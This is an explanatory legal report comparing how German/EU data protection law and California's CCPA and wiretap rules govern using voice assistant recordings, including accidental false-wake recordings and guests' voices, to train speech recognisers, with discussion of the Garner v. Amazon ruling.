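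Consent is freely given only if users can realistically refuse. An assistant can set reminders without the recordings being used for training, so a company that switched off the assistant for everyone who refused would have trouble defending the consent it obtained. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the company must be able to prove who agreed. In Germany, a parent must give or authorise consent if the user is under 16.

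Recordings like the insulin command need explicit consent because they reveal health data. A general switch labelled "help improve our services" is too vague. The company would have a better chance of getting valid consent if it told users that it wants to keep recordings of their commands to train its speech recognition, that the recordings may reveal health, religion or other sensitive matters, and that the assistant will work even if they refuse. The switch would be off by default, with a separate one beside it for human review.

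Consent has its own limits. The account holder can agree to the use of their own voice but cannot agree for the guest.

### The impact assessment

Article 35 of GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The EDPB considers it "very likely" that voice assistants need one. Regulators use nine criteria to identify high-risk processing, and meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. Training on assistant recordings can easily meet four: sensitive data, large scale, new technology, and data about vulnerable people such as children.

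The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures against them. It should include the comparison between recognisers trained with and without the extra recordings. The company would also have to consider what happens if a reviewer recognises a voice, someone steals the archive, or a filter misses a health command. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the company must consult the regulator before it begins processing.

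An assessment does not provide a legal ground. If using a recording requires consent, a company without valid consent can't lawfully use it, even if its security is excellent.

### When a supplier trains on its clients' recordings

Many organisations buy speech recognition from a supplier, which usually acts as a processor, handling the data on the client's behalf. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, covered this arrangement in its January and April 2026 guidance on voice transcription. A supplier that retrains its model on the voice data normally becomes a separate controller for the retraining, like the assistant's maker in the EDPB's example of the bank's voice app.

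A supplier that trains its own models on a client's recordings needs its own legal ground and cannot rely on the client's. The client also needs a justification for sharing the recordings for this training. Calling the supplier a processor in the contract doesn't change this, because Article 28(10) of GDPR treats a processor that decides the purpose and means of processing as a controller. A supplier that adjusts a model only for one client, on that client's instructions, has a stronger claim to remain a processor.

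### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and several other laws. Three of the proposed changes concern training.

The best-known proposal is a new Article 88c, which would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The Commission's text keeps the balancing test and adds safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. It also makes an exception where another EU or national law explicitly requires consent. The device-access rule is such a law, so Article 88c alone would not have freed assistant makers from asking for consent.

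A second amendment would create an exception in Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in AI training. The company would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would have to protect the data instead. This exception could matter more to assistant makers than Article 88c, because at present a few health commands can bring a whole training set under Article 9.

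The Commission also wanted new exceptions to the consent requirement for reading data from devices, chiefly for measuring audiences and for security, but none for training speech recognisers.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in February 2026 in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus*. They considered Article 88c unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 had already accepted legitimate interests for AI models, according to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that they supported the sensitive-data exception only where such data are "incidental and residual". They welcomed the limited new exceptions for reading data from devices, according to *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB's press release on the opinion.

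The words "incidental and residual" would leave the position of voice assistants uncertain. A maker doesn't set out to collect health data, so it could call the insulin command incidental. But people routinely use assistants to manage medicines and appointments, so the maker knows to expect such commands.

The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their minds about Article 88c. They opposed it in their draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Five weeks later it was back in a new draft, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*. The position they agreed on 21 October includes it as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises it as allowing companies to develop and operate AI on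 the basis of legitimate interests, without consent.

Critics and supporters disagree about how much this would change. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in *AI*, a statement from October 2026, that the text would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. It adds that the safeguards merely repeat duties that companies already have, including the duty to let people object in certain cases. White reports that the governments present the article as a clarification of the legal ground, together with a need for appropriate safeguards. The effect depends largely on whether companies would still have to pass the balancing test. According to Cornelißen, the article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains that test, so noyb's reading is possible but not the only one.

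The governments want to keep the ePrivacy Directive's rules on device access and lengthen the list of purposes that need no consent. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) lists providing a service, measuring audiences and securing the user's device. A company might argue that training is part of providing its service, but it would face the same objection as it does now, that the assistant can carry out the request without training. White reports that the governments' mandate also includes safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data to train AI.

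None of this was law in December 2026. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the governments and the Commission, and Rudl expected it to do so in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in October. In December, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that a split within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, had paused the talks. Svenskt Näringsliv is a Swedish business association that wants the reform to go further. Governments are also divided. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position, whereas noyb names Germany as a supporter. Germany may have favoured the AI article but opposed the package as a whole, since it had wanted an impact assessment first and objected to some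 of the cookie rules.

### Deciding what to do with the German insulin command

For the user in Germany, the law as it stands in December 2026 leads to these decisions:

| Purpose | Device-access rule | Article 6 ground | Article 9 exception | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the reminder | No consent needed | Contract | Explicit consent, for health data | Set it |
| Training the recogniser | Consent | Consent | Explicit consent, for health data | Only if the user has opted in |
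| Identifying the speaker | Consent, unless the user has asked for the feature | Consent | Explicit consent, for biometric and health data | Only for members of the household who have enrolled |
| Profiling an interest in diabetes | Consent | Consent | Explicit consent, for health data | Do not do it |

A contract with the user is a ground for setting the reminder under Article 6, but Article 9 has no general exception for contracts. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent give the example of an airline that needs to know about a passenger's disability to provide assistance. The airline can ask for explicit consent, and that consent is freely given even though the assistance depends on it, because the airline cannot help without the information. An assistant's maker can likewise explain during setup that commands may reveal health information and ask for explicit consent to use that information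 to carry them out. It could argue that the spoken command is itself explicit consent, but asking in advance is safer.

The company should check the user's setting before it copies the recording into the training data. If it is off, the company should delete the audio once the reminder is set, unless it has another valid reason to keep it. The reminder needs only text and a time. If the setting is on, the company must still remove the guest's voice or leave the clip out. It can send the recording to a reviewer to correct "insulation" only if the user has also agreed to human review.

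The company doesn't need to identify who is talking to set a reminder on a shared smart speaker, although recognizing voices helps if several people live in the home. The EDPB expects the company to offer another way for users to identify themselves, since otherwise people who wanted personal reminders would have little choice about providing a voiceprint. On a phone, for instance, the user could unlock the screen with a code.

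Inferring a user's interest in diabetes and using it for personalised content or advertising would need explicit consent. The EDPB never regards advertising as part of a service that the user has requested. Consent is not enough for advertisements on online platforms, such as marketplaces or social networks, because Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits them from showing people advertisements based on profiling with special category data.

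## What California law asks before recordings are used for training

In California, a company may generally train its own speech recogniser on its adult users' recordings without asking them first. The CCPA has no equivalent of GDPR's legal grounds or of the device-access rule. Instead, the company must tell people about the training when it collects the recordings. The training must also either be something they would reasonably expect or serve a disclosed purpose compatible with those expectations. If it meets neither condition, the company needs consent. Other laws, especially the state's wiretap law, may require consent to make the recording itself.

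The rules come from sections 1798.100 to 1798.199 of the Civil Code and from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). The agency, known as the CPPA, recently renamed itself CalPrivacy, according to BakerHostetler's *California Privacy in 2026* (2026). Breaking one of its regulations violates the CCPA.

### What the company must say when it collects recordings

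Under section 1798.100, when or before a company collects personal information, it must tell people which categories it collects, what it uses them for and whether it sells or shares them. Regulation 7012 requires the notice to list sensitive categories too. The notice must also state how long the company intends to keep each category or, if it can't give a period, how it will decide the period. A company that gives no notice may not collect the information.

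For a voice assistant, an adequate notice might say that the company records commands, uses them to respond and to train its speech recognition, and keeps them for 18 months. A promise to keep recordings "as long as necessary" gives neither a retention period nor a real criterion for setting one. If the notice is part of an online privacy policy, the link to it must lead straight to the relevant passage.

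Many smart speakers have no screen, so the buyer usually sees the notice in a phone app during setup. A guest never sees it, although the CCPA protects any California resident, with or without an account. The regulations suggest signs for coffee shops and rental cars but give no example for a private home. CalPrivacy invited comments on its notice rules until May 2026, but its *Laws & Regulations* lists no proposed changes.

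### Whether people would expect the training

Regulation 7002 turns the CCPA's rule on expected and compatible purposes, in section 1798.100(c), into a series of questions:

1. Would people reasonably expect the company to collect recordings for training? The answer depends on their relationship with the company, the kind and amount of data, how the company obtains the data, how clearly it explains the purpose, and whether the involvement of any other company is apparent.
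2. If not, is training still compatible with the context? This depends mainly on how strong the link is between what people expected and what the company wants to do.
3. If the answer to both questions is no, has the person consented?
4. In every case, including when people have consented, is the use reasonably necessary and proportionate?

In the agency's examples, the link is strong when a company uses information from a service to repair errors in that service, and weak when a cloud storage company uses customers' files to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. Using recordings to train an assistant not to transcribe "insulin" as "insulation" is much closer to the first example. Using the same recordings to build a voice-cloning product would be closer to the second, and the company would probably need consent.

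A user could reply with another of the agency's examples, in which someone who registers a fingerprint to unlock a phone likely expects the company to use it only for unlocking. Someone who asks for a reminder may similarly expect the company to use the recording only for the reminder. This argument is reasonable on the first question, particularly if the company mentioned training only deep in a privacy policy. It is weaker on the second, because a compatible purpose doesn't have to be the one the user had in mind. A clear statement during setup would help the company on both questions, but disclosure is only one of the five factors, so announcing a use doesn't always make it acceptable.

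The fourth question is how much the company may use. The answer depends on the minimum information the purpose requires, the possible harm to people, and safeguards such as encryption and automatic deletion. Training needs audio and a correct transcript, but it rarely needs the customer's name and may not need every customer's commands. A company could compare recognisers trained with and without the extra recordings. The results would be good evidence here and would also help the company show necessity in Europe.

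For old commands, the regulation's test is based on what users expected when the commands were recorded. A company that told users in 2021 that it recorded commands only to carry them out can't change those expectations by rewriting its privacy policy in 2026. It could still argue that improving the same assistant is compatible with that purpose, but a less closely related use would need a new notice and consent.

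### What counts as consent in California

California's standard for consent is close to Europe's, and under both, accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Refusing must be as easy as agreeing, so the agency rejects a choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later", and a "Yes" button larger than the "No" button. The company must also separate any use that needs consent from the uses necessary for the service, and people must be able to withdraw consent.

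If an assistant maker offers customers a discount in return for keeping their recordings, the regulations treat the discount as a financial incentive, which customers must opt in to. The company must also give them a good-faith estimate of what their data is worth to it and explain how it calculated the figure.

### Improving a service and internal research

Section 1798.140 of the Civil Code lists eight "business purposes", three of which could cover training a recogniser: repairing errors that impair existing functions, doing internal research for technological development, and improving a service or device that the company owns, makes or controls.

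A purpose's inclusion on this list does not by itself permit the use. The definition repeats the requirement that the use be necessary and proportionate, and under regulation 7002, inclusion is only one consideration in deciding whether the purpose is compatible.

Of the three purposes, improving a service fits ongoing training best. Repairing errors suggests a specific fault, while general training aims to improve accuracy for everyone. Relying on internal research could bring extra duties. The statute defines "research" as work designed to contribute to public or scientific knowledge, and if such research reuses information from customers' interactions with a service, the company must later deidentify it and protect it against reidentification. It is unclear whether these conditions apply to internal product development, which a company may never publish. A company that relies on improving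 its service doesn't face this uncertainty, and it has a stronger position if the recordings contain sensitive information.

### Sending recordings to a contractor

A company can send recordings to a contractor, such as a transcription firm, without offering users an opt-out. The company needs a written contract that names the specific purpose, prohibits the contractor from selling the recordings or using them for its own purposes, and lets the company check that the contractor complies. Without a contract that meets the rules, the firm is not legally a contractor and the transfer may count as a sale. A company that never uses its right to check may lose the defence that it had no reason to suspect misuse.

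California law gives suppliers more freedom than GDPR, under which a supplier normally needs its own legal ground to train on its clients' data. Under regulation 7050, a contractor may use a client's information internally to build or improve the service it provides to that client, even if the contract doesn't mention this. In the agency's example, an email marketing company may use people's responses to one client's messages to improve the service it offers everyone, but it may not use that client's mailing list to send emails for another client.

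By the same reasoning, a speech recognition supplier could train on one bank's calls and offer the improved recogniser to other banks, as long as it didn't share the calls with them. California's rules generally prohibit a contractor from combining information from different clients, so combining many banks' calls in one training set is riskier. But in another example, a delivery company may use its clients' addresses to find faulty ones, so the agency evidently accepts some learning across clients.

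### Giving recordings to a partner or a buyer

The CCPA defines a sale as making personal information available to a third party for "monetary or other valuable consideration". A company is therefore probably selling its recordings if it lets a partner train on them in return for cheaper computing or access to the partner's model, even if the partner pays no money. The CCPA defines sharing more narrowly, as disclosure for advertising based on people's activity across different companies.

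A company may sell adults' recordings without asking first, but under section 1798.120 it must let them opt out at any time. Once someone opts out, the company must stop selling their recordings as soon as feasible, within 15 business days at most, and must generally wait at least 12 months before asking them to opt back in. If it sells information from a connected device, it must make sure people encounter the opt-out notice before or when the device starts collecting that information. The sale must also pass the expectations test in regulation 7002, which will be difficult for household recordings.

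A company also needs each person's consent before it sells recordings that it collected while it had no opt-out notice, for example because its policy said that it never sold personal information.

Transferring voice assistant recordings as part of a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy is not a sale under the CCPA if the buyer takes control of all or part of the business and uses the recordings consistently with the law. The buyer must respect opt-outs that customers gave the previous owner. If it wants to use the recordings in a way that is materially inconsistent with what the previous owner promised, it must first notify customers prominently so that they can exercise their choices. Even with this notice, the buyer cannot make retroactive policy changes that would violate California's law against unfair and deceptive practices.

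### When users can limit sensitive information

Section 1798.121 of the CCPA also lets people limit a company's use of their sensitive personal information to what the service needs and certain other purposes. These purposes include improving a service or device, but not internal research. This gives a company a second reason to describe its training as improvement, if that description is accurate.

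Regulation 7027 gives the exceptions in more detail, and two of them fit speech recognition well. The first covers checking the quality of a product and improving a service or device. In the agency's example, a car rental company uses a customer's driving licence to test whether its software reads licences correctly. Testing whether a recogniser transcribes "insulin" correctly is much the same, but with audio.

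The second exception applies when a company does not use sensitive information to infer characteristics about a person. For example, a website qualifies if it lets people search for articles about their health condition and uses what they type only to run the search. By the same reasoning, a recogniser would qualify if it learns to match sounds to words without recording that the speaker has diabetes. The right to limit therefore usually does not cover ordinary training, even if the recordings contain sensitive information.

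The second exception may not cover all of training. A company might label recordings by the speaker's accent or apparent age to check that a recogniser works equally well for everyone, and an accent label could count as an inference about ethnic origin. The company would then have to rely on the exception for improving its service and show that the labels were necessary and proportionate.

### Recordings of people under 16

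The CCPA requires opt-in consent before a company sells or shares recordings of someone under 16, but not merely because the company trains its own recogniser on them. People aged 13 to 15 can give this consent themselves, but a parent or guardian must give it for younger children. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) separately requires parental consent, with some exceptions, before an online service knowingly collects information from children under 13.

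These California rules apply if the company knows that the speaker is under 16 or wilfully disregards the speaker's age. A company that offers children's profiles on its devices could hardly claim not to know that children use them. An unknown child who speaks to a parent's device is a harder case, since the company may have only the sound of the voice to indicate age.

Under the current regulations, all personal information about someone the company knows to be under 16 is sensitive. A 14-year-old's request for a song therefore gets the same protection as information revealing an adult's religion. The exceptions to the right to limit still apply, so training on the request may be lawful without consent, but the company must assess the risks.

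### Risk assessments since 2026

Since 1 January 2026, companies have had to carry out a risk assessment before starting any of the activities listed in regulation 7150. For activities that began earlier and are still going on, they have until 31 December 2027, according to Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm. Four items on the list matter most for voice recordings:

- selling or sharing personal information
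- processing sensitive personal information
- using personal information to train automated systems that make significant decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to
- using it to train systems that verify identity, recognise emotions, or identify or profile people by their physical characteristics

Training an ordinary speech recogniser is not on the list, because it transcribes words without identifying the speaker or inferring how the speaker feels. Training a system to identify speakers or to detect anger from tone of voice is on the list. A company that trains an ordinary recogniser also needs an assessment if it plans to let another team use the same recordings for speaker identification, because the rule covers both planned uses and uses the company permits others to make.

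Most assistant makers will nevertheless need an assessment for ordinary training, because a large set of household recordings will contain prayers, dictated messages and the voices of people the maker knows are children. All of these can be sensitive personal information. The right to limit doesn't apply if the maker draws no inferences from this information, but regulation 7150 has no similar exception. Its only exception for sensitive information covers the administration of employees and contractors. An unfiltered archive would almost certainly require an assessment, though a small training set of adults setting timers might not.

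In the assessment, the company must describe the training, its benefits, its risks to privacy and the planned safeguards. The agency does not accept "to improve our services" as a purpose, so the company would have to write something like "to reduce errors in the names of medicines". The company must also state the minimum information it needs, how long it will keep the recordings, roughly how many people they come from and who will receive them. The safeguards that the regulations say a company may consider include federated learning and differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect the result. A company that uses either one must still complete the assessment.

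The stated goal of California's risk assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. The regulations don't explicitly require a company to abandon such processing, but a company that went ahead after finding that the risks were greater would have trouble defending itself. California has no equivalent of GDPR's duty to consult the regulator if a high risk remains.

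Companies must send the agency a summary of their 2026 and 2027 assessments by 1 April 2028, and an executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the company conducted them. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the full reports, which the company must provide within 30 days. A company can reuse its European impact assessment if it adds anything California's rules require that the European document lacks. It must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, such as a new purpose for the recordings.

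### Who can sue and what regulators have done

Only the agency and the Attorney General can take action against a company for training on recordings in breach of the CCPA. Individuals can sue under section 1798.150 if someone steals certain unencrypted and unredacted information because the company lacked reasonable security. Each person can claim between $107 and $799 per incident, or their actual losses if those are higher. The information covered includes medical information and biometric data used to authenticate someone. A stolen voiceprint could therefore qualify, and a stolen recording of the insulin command might too if the company had stored it with the user's name.

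No public CCPA penalty appears to have involved a voice assistant's recordings. General Motors paid the record CCPA penalty for selling location and driving data. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) reported the agency's $1.35 million settlement with the retailer Tractor Supply, which did not concern voice assistants either. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million over children's Alexa recordings, but the US government brought that case under federal law.

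The lack of a public case is weak evidence that regulators accept current practice. In September 2025 the agency's staff said that hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions were in progress and that many of the companies involved did not yet know.

### The insulin command in California and Germany

When the user in California says "remind me to take my insulin at eight", the company can set the reminder because that is exactly what the user expects. For adding the recording to the training data, the two places compare as follows:

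| | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The user must opt in | None needed if users would expect the training or it is compatible with what they expect |
| Notice | A specific explanation when asking for consent | Categories, purposes and retention periods, at or before collection |
| Objection | The user can refuse, or withdraw consent later | No right to object to the company's own training; a right to opt out of a sale |
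| Sensitive content | Explicit consent, because the command reveals diabetes | Probably no right to limit, if the company trains only on the words |
| The guest | Remove the voice or leave out the clip | No explicit rule for guests in homes; safest to do the same as in Germany |

Once a company has given proper notice, users in California have little control over whether their recordings are used for training. Users who object can use any setting the company chooses to offer, ask the company to delete the recordings, or stop using the assistant.

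The Californian company's case for training is weakest for the guest's voice. The test in Regulation 7002 covers the expectations of everyone whose information the company collects, and the guest has no relationship with the company, has seen no notice and was talking to somebody else. If training on the guest's voice fails this test, the company needs the guest's consent, which it has no practical way to get.

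Identifying the speaker uses sensitive biometric information, but the right to limit does not apply if the household has turned on voice recognition and would expect it to work. The guest, however, has not turned it on. Noting an interest in diabetes to choose later advertisements is much harder to justify. The company would be using health information to infer something about the user, so it would have to offer the right to limit. It would probably also need consent, because few people expect a medicine reminder to affect the advertisements they see.

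## Recordings made by mistake and people who never agreed

Voice assistants also record people who don't mean to speak to them, such as a guest in the kitchen while a user asks for an insulin reminder, or everyone in the room after a false wake. Much of the public evidence about such recordings comes from *Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit that people living with Alexa devices brought in 2021. On 31 March 2026 the US District Court for the Western District of Washington decided which of their claims could continue.

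### How often assistants wake by mistake

By the court's figures, about one in a million of an Alexa device's wake decisions produces a false wake. At 2.4 million decisions a month, or roughly one a second, this gives:

2,400,000 decisions × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes a month

The plaintiffs' evidence of one to three false wakes per device a month is consistent with the figure of 2.4, though both may come from Amazon's own records. The court also puts false wakes at about 1% of recordings. At 2.4 false wakes a month, an average device would make about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day, which is believable for a household that uses Alexa regularly.

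Even a rate this low produces many recordings. Ten million devices with 2.4 false wakes each per month would send the company 24 million accidental recordings a month, or about 33,000 hours of audio if each lasted five seconds. Amazon called false wakes "exceedingly rare" internally but declined to call them even "very rare" in public, because most people will eventually experience one. Some households have far more than the average, and the court gives the examples of homes where somebody is named Alexa or drives a Lexus.

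Researchers measured false wakes directly in 2019 and 2020. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series to as many as seven smart speakers at once, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They filmed the lights that come on when a speaker wakes, then searched the subtitles to rule out cases where an actor had said the wake word. The highest rate they reported was 0.95 false wakes an hour. Most false wakes were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture part of a private conversation. Most did not recur when the researchers replayed the same audio, so a household could not easily learn which phrases to avoid.

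In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr and colleagues used 13 samples of television, news and other speech, each about 24 hours long. They replayed every suspected trigger ten times, and two reviewers confirmed that nobody had said the wake word. These are the results for the wake words in American English:

| Wake word | False wakes in 312 hours of audio | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hey Siri | 9 | 0.03 |
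| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 0.07 |
| Echo | 43 | 0.14 |
| Amazon | 67 | 0.21 |
| Computer | 80 | 0.26 |
| Alexa | 100 | 0.32 |
| Cortana | 198 | 0.63 |

The researchers played each sample twice and looked for triggers in both runs, so the rate for a single playing would be somewhat lower. Many of the mistakes came from phrases that sound like the wake words, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". None of the speakers activated during about six hours of noise without speech.

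At the rate for "Alexa", seven and a half hours of speech would cause as many false wakes as Amazon's figures imply for a month. One reason for the gap is that the smart speakers in the test stood about a metre from a loudspeaker that played almost constantly, whereas a smart speaker at home spends most of its time in silence. Manufacturers have also had six years to improve their detectors. The counts may differ too, because Schönherr and colleagues included false wakes that the company's server then rejected, and it is unclear whether Amazon's figure does. Depending on the wake word, about half of the false wakes got past the server. The Echo the researchers examined sent the server at least one or two seconds of audio even when the false wake was rejected.

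More recent evidence from homes is closer to the court's figures. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study, counted 15 false wakes in 2,552 interactions with Alexa, or about 0.6%. Alexa also failed to respond to 69 genuine requests. Participants reacted to only 40% of the false wakes and may not have noticed the others.

Developers are also trying to catch false wakes after the recogniser has transcribed the speech. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) tests such a filter on a set of activations that an existing system had misclassified. The filter caught about 40% of the false wakes in this set but also rejected about 30% of the genuine requests. If transcription happens on a server, such a filter can identify recordings for deletion but cannot stop the device from sending them.

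### What European law requires after a false wake

In paragraph 30 of its 2021 guidelines, the EDPB considers it "highly unlikely" that either exception to the device-access rule applies to accidental recordings, which makes sense because nobody has requested a service. It also thinks an accidental activation is very unlikely to count as consent. For example, a person who sets off the assistant by saying "a lesson" to a friend has not agreed to anything. A company that becomes aware of such a recording must check that it has a legal ground for each purpose, and otherwise delete it.

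Paragraph 109 is stricter. If a company discovers during its review that a recording came from a mistaken activation, the EDPB recommends that it immediately delete the recording and all associated data, and not use them for any purpose. Under paragraph 30, but not under paragraph 109, the company could argue that a user's existing consent to training also covers accidental recordings of that user's voice.

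The EDPB counts automated review as a way for a company to become aware that a recording was accidental, even if no person has listened to it. If the company's server rejects a supposed wake word, the company has good reason to treat the audio as accidental. Amazon has disclosed in its FAQs since at least 2019 that it keeps false wakes the same way as other recordings. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company would find that practice very hard to justify in Germany.

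Deleting these recordings removes useful training examples, since real false wakes help a wake-word detector learn not to repeat them. But a company could train its detector without keeping anyone's private conversation, by using material like the accidental triggers that Schönherr and colleagues collected. They searched a pronouncing dictionary for words and phrases that sound like wake words, had a speech synthesiser read them aloud, and found triggers for every smart speaker they tested. They published more than 1,000 verified triggers for other researchers to use.

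### Why it is hard to inform a guest

GDPR requires a company to inform people when it collects their data. The EDPB applies this to registered users, others who knowingly use the device, and "accidental users", who activate it without realising. The company must inform all of them by the time it processes their data. The EDPB admits this could be especially difficult in practice.

A company whose voice assistant records a guest must inform the guest even if doing so would take disproportionate effort. GDPR's exception for disproportionate effort covers only personal data obtained from another source, and the assistant's microphone collects the data directly from the guest. The host is not responsible instead, since GDPR exempts purely household activities. Under Recital 18, that exemption does not extend to companies that provide the means for those activities.

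The EDPB suggests following the practice of call centres, which tell callers that they are recording and where to find the privacy policy. A smart speaker could make a similar announcement each time it activates, but by then it would already have recorded the guest, and few households would tolerate hearing the announcement every time.

A light or sound is more practical, and the EDPB wants devices to use both so people with impaired sight or hearing can tell when a device is sending audio. The lights seem to be fairly reliable. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo they examined sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Their analysis of network traffic suggested the same of the other assistants except Xiaomi's, which seemed to upload some near misses without switching on the light. But a guest cannot learn from a light who will receive the recording, or that the company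 might use it for training.

The EDPB also recommends filtering out other voices where possible. But a filter that keeps only the user's voice would compare the guest's voice biometrically, just as speaker identification does. Separating voices by direction would avoid this, but would work poorly if the guest stood next to the user.

A guest may also ask the assistant for a song. The company can use the recording to play the song, but under the EDPB's guidelines it should leave the recording out of the training data, even if the host has opted in.

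### How wiretap law adds a consent rule

Wiretap laws can require consent for a recording even when the CCPA does not. Legislatures originally wrote them to stop people from secretly listening to telephone calls and private conversations.

The federal Wiretap Act allows a recording if one party to the conversation has consented, unless the purpose is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. California is stricter. Section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). People can sue for $5,000 per violation, or three times their actual losses if that is more.

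Suppose a smart speaker in California activates by mistake while its owner is telling a guest about a diagnosis. The company can argue that the owner consented by accepting its terms, which may be enough under federal law. Section 632 also requires the guest's consent if the conversation was confidential. The company would probably reply that the section covers only intentional recording and that this recording was accidental. It is difficult to say whether a mistake can be intentional when the company knows roughly how often it will happen, and this question is also central to the federal claims in *Garner*.

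Recording the insulin command is easier to defend because the user is speaking to the assistant, which makes the company a party to the communication. But the guest's background conversation is not addressed to the company, and under California law the owner cannot consent for the guest.

Wiretap law can also affect training. The federal act prohibits using a communication that one knows was illegally intercepted, so a company that trained on such a recording might violate the act a second time. Training can also strengthen a plaintiff's case over the recording itself. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman alleges that a voice agent answered her call to a Chipotle restaurant and kept the conversation to improve SoundHound's models. She argues that this made SoundHound a third party with its own purposes, not just the restaurant's tool. She also says that a warning that the call "will be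 recorded" did not tell her about SoundHound. Other plaintiffs have had trouble showing harm. In July 2026 a federal court dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed.

### What the court decided in Garner v. Amazon

The plaintiffs in *Garner* include registrants, who set up an Alexa device themselves, and other people who live in households with one. According to ConsumerAffairs, they alleged that Amazon designed Alexa "to illegally and surreptitiously intercept billions of private conversations". Amazon denies wrongdoing and says there is no evidence that Alexa ever captured any plaintiff's conversation. Evidence in the 2026 ruling suggests that Alexa has had hundreds of millions of false wakes since its launch, some of which captured only noise or stray words.

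Registered Alexa users lost their wiretap claims against Amazon in 2022 because the court found that they had consented in advance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022). In July 2025 Judge Robert Lasnik let them sue as a class under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. He refused to certify a class of people who had not registered a device because they had proposed no way of working out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025).

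Under the Consumer Protection Act, the registrants had to show, among other things, that Amazon had acted unfairly or deceptively and had thereby caused an injury to their business or property. In March 2026 the court dismissed this claim. Several of the complaints failed because Amazon had disclosed what it was doing:

- Its registration materials disclosed that false wakes happen, and it had made no public statement about their frequency that could mislead anyone.
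- Its FAQs had explained since 2014 that recordings include some audio from before the wake word.
- Its terms said that it kept recordings and used them to improve its services, without limiting this to Alexa.

The court assumed in the registrants' favour that Amazon had misled people about its use of false wakes during some of the period before the FAQs became clearer. It also assumed that Amazon had not kept its promise to delete audio on request, and that the promise was misleading because Amazon kept the transcripts regardless. The court made these assumptions to decide the motion and did not find that Amazon had done these things.

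Even with these assumptions, the registrants could not show that the conduct had harmed them. None of them claimed to have tried to delete a recording, and undisputed evidence showed that no human reviewer had listened to their false wakes. They argued that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying for it. The court assumed for the sake of argument that this was an injury, but the registrants had no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading, so they couldn't prove that the statements had caused the injury. Since few people read such documents, this will be an obstacle for many similar claims. A customer who had relied on Amazon's promise and asked it to delete a recording would have a stronger case.

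### Why some household members can still sue

Four people who had not registered a device still had wiretap claims against Amazon. The court dismissed a New Hampshire man's claim because he had bought the device with his wife and authorised her to register it for both of them. Lorlie Tesoriero, of Washington, could continue with her claim because Amazon had not proved that her husband was acting for her when he set up their device.

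Amazon's terms say they also bind anyone else who uses the device under the account. Judge Lasnik held that these users' wiretap claims don't depend on that contract, and that using an appliance someone else bought doesn't bind a person to its terms. This reasoning would also help a guest.

The court found that Tesoriero consented to being recorded when she gave Alexa a command, because the device cannot work without recording it. She gave no such consent during a false wake, because she was talking to someone at home. But after she sued in 2021, she knew about false wakes and kept living with the device, so the court held that she had implicitly consented to accidental recordings from then on.

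That conclusion would be very hard to reach under GDPR, because merely staying in a room with a device would not meet its standard for consent. Under the court's approach, a host who warns guests about false wakes treats them more fairly but may weaken any claim they would have under Washington law.

Tesoriero still has to show that Amazon recorded private conversations. Very short or unintelligible recordings may not qualify, so the court said somebody would have to examine them individually. Claims under Florida and Maryland law survived because Amazon had not analysed those states' laws separately, which makes that result less informative.

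The three remaining plaintiffs can also pursue federal claims over false wakes. Amazon says it did not intercept anything intentionally. The court replied that Amazon had sold the devices knowing that about one recording in 100 would be a false wake, and left the question of intent for trial. Whether the plaintiffs should have expected such recordings before they sued must also be decided at trial.

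The case will not settle how section 632 applies to voice assistants. Kaeli Garner hoped to represent Californians who had not registered a device, but the court found that she had registered one and accepted terms that apply Washington law.

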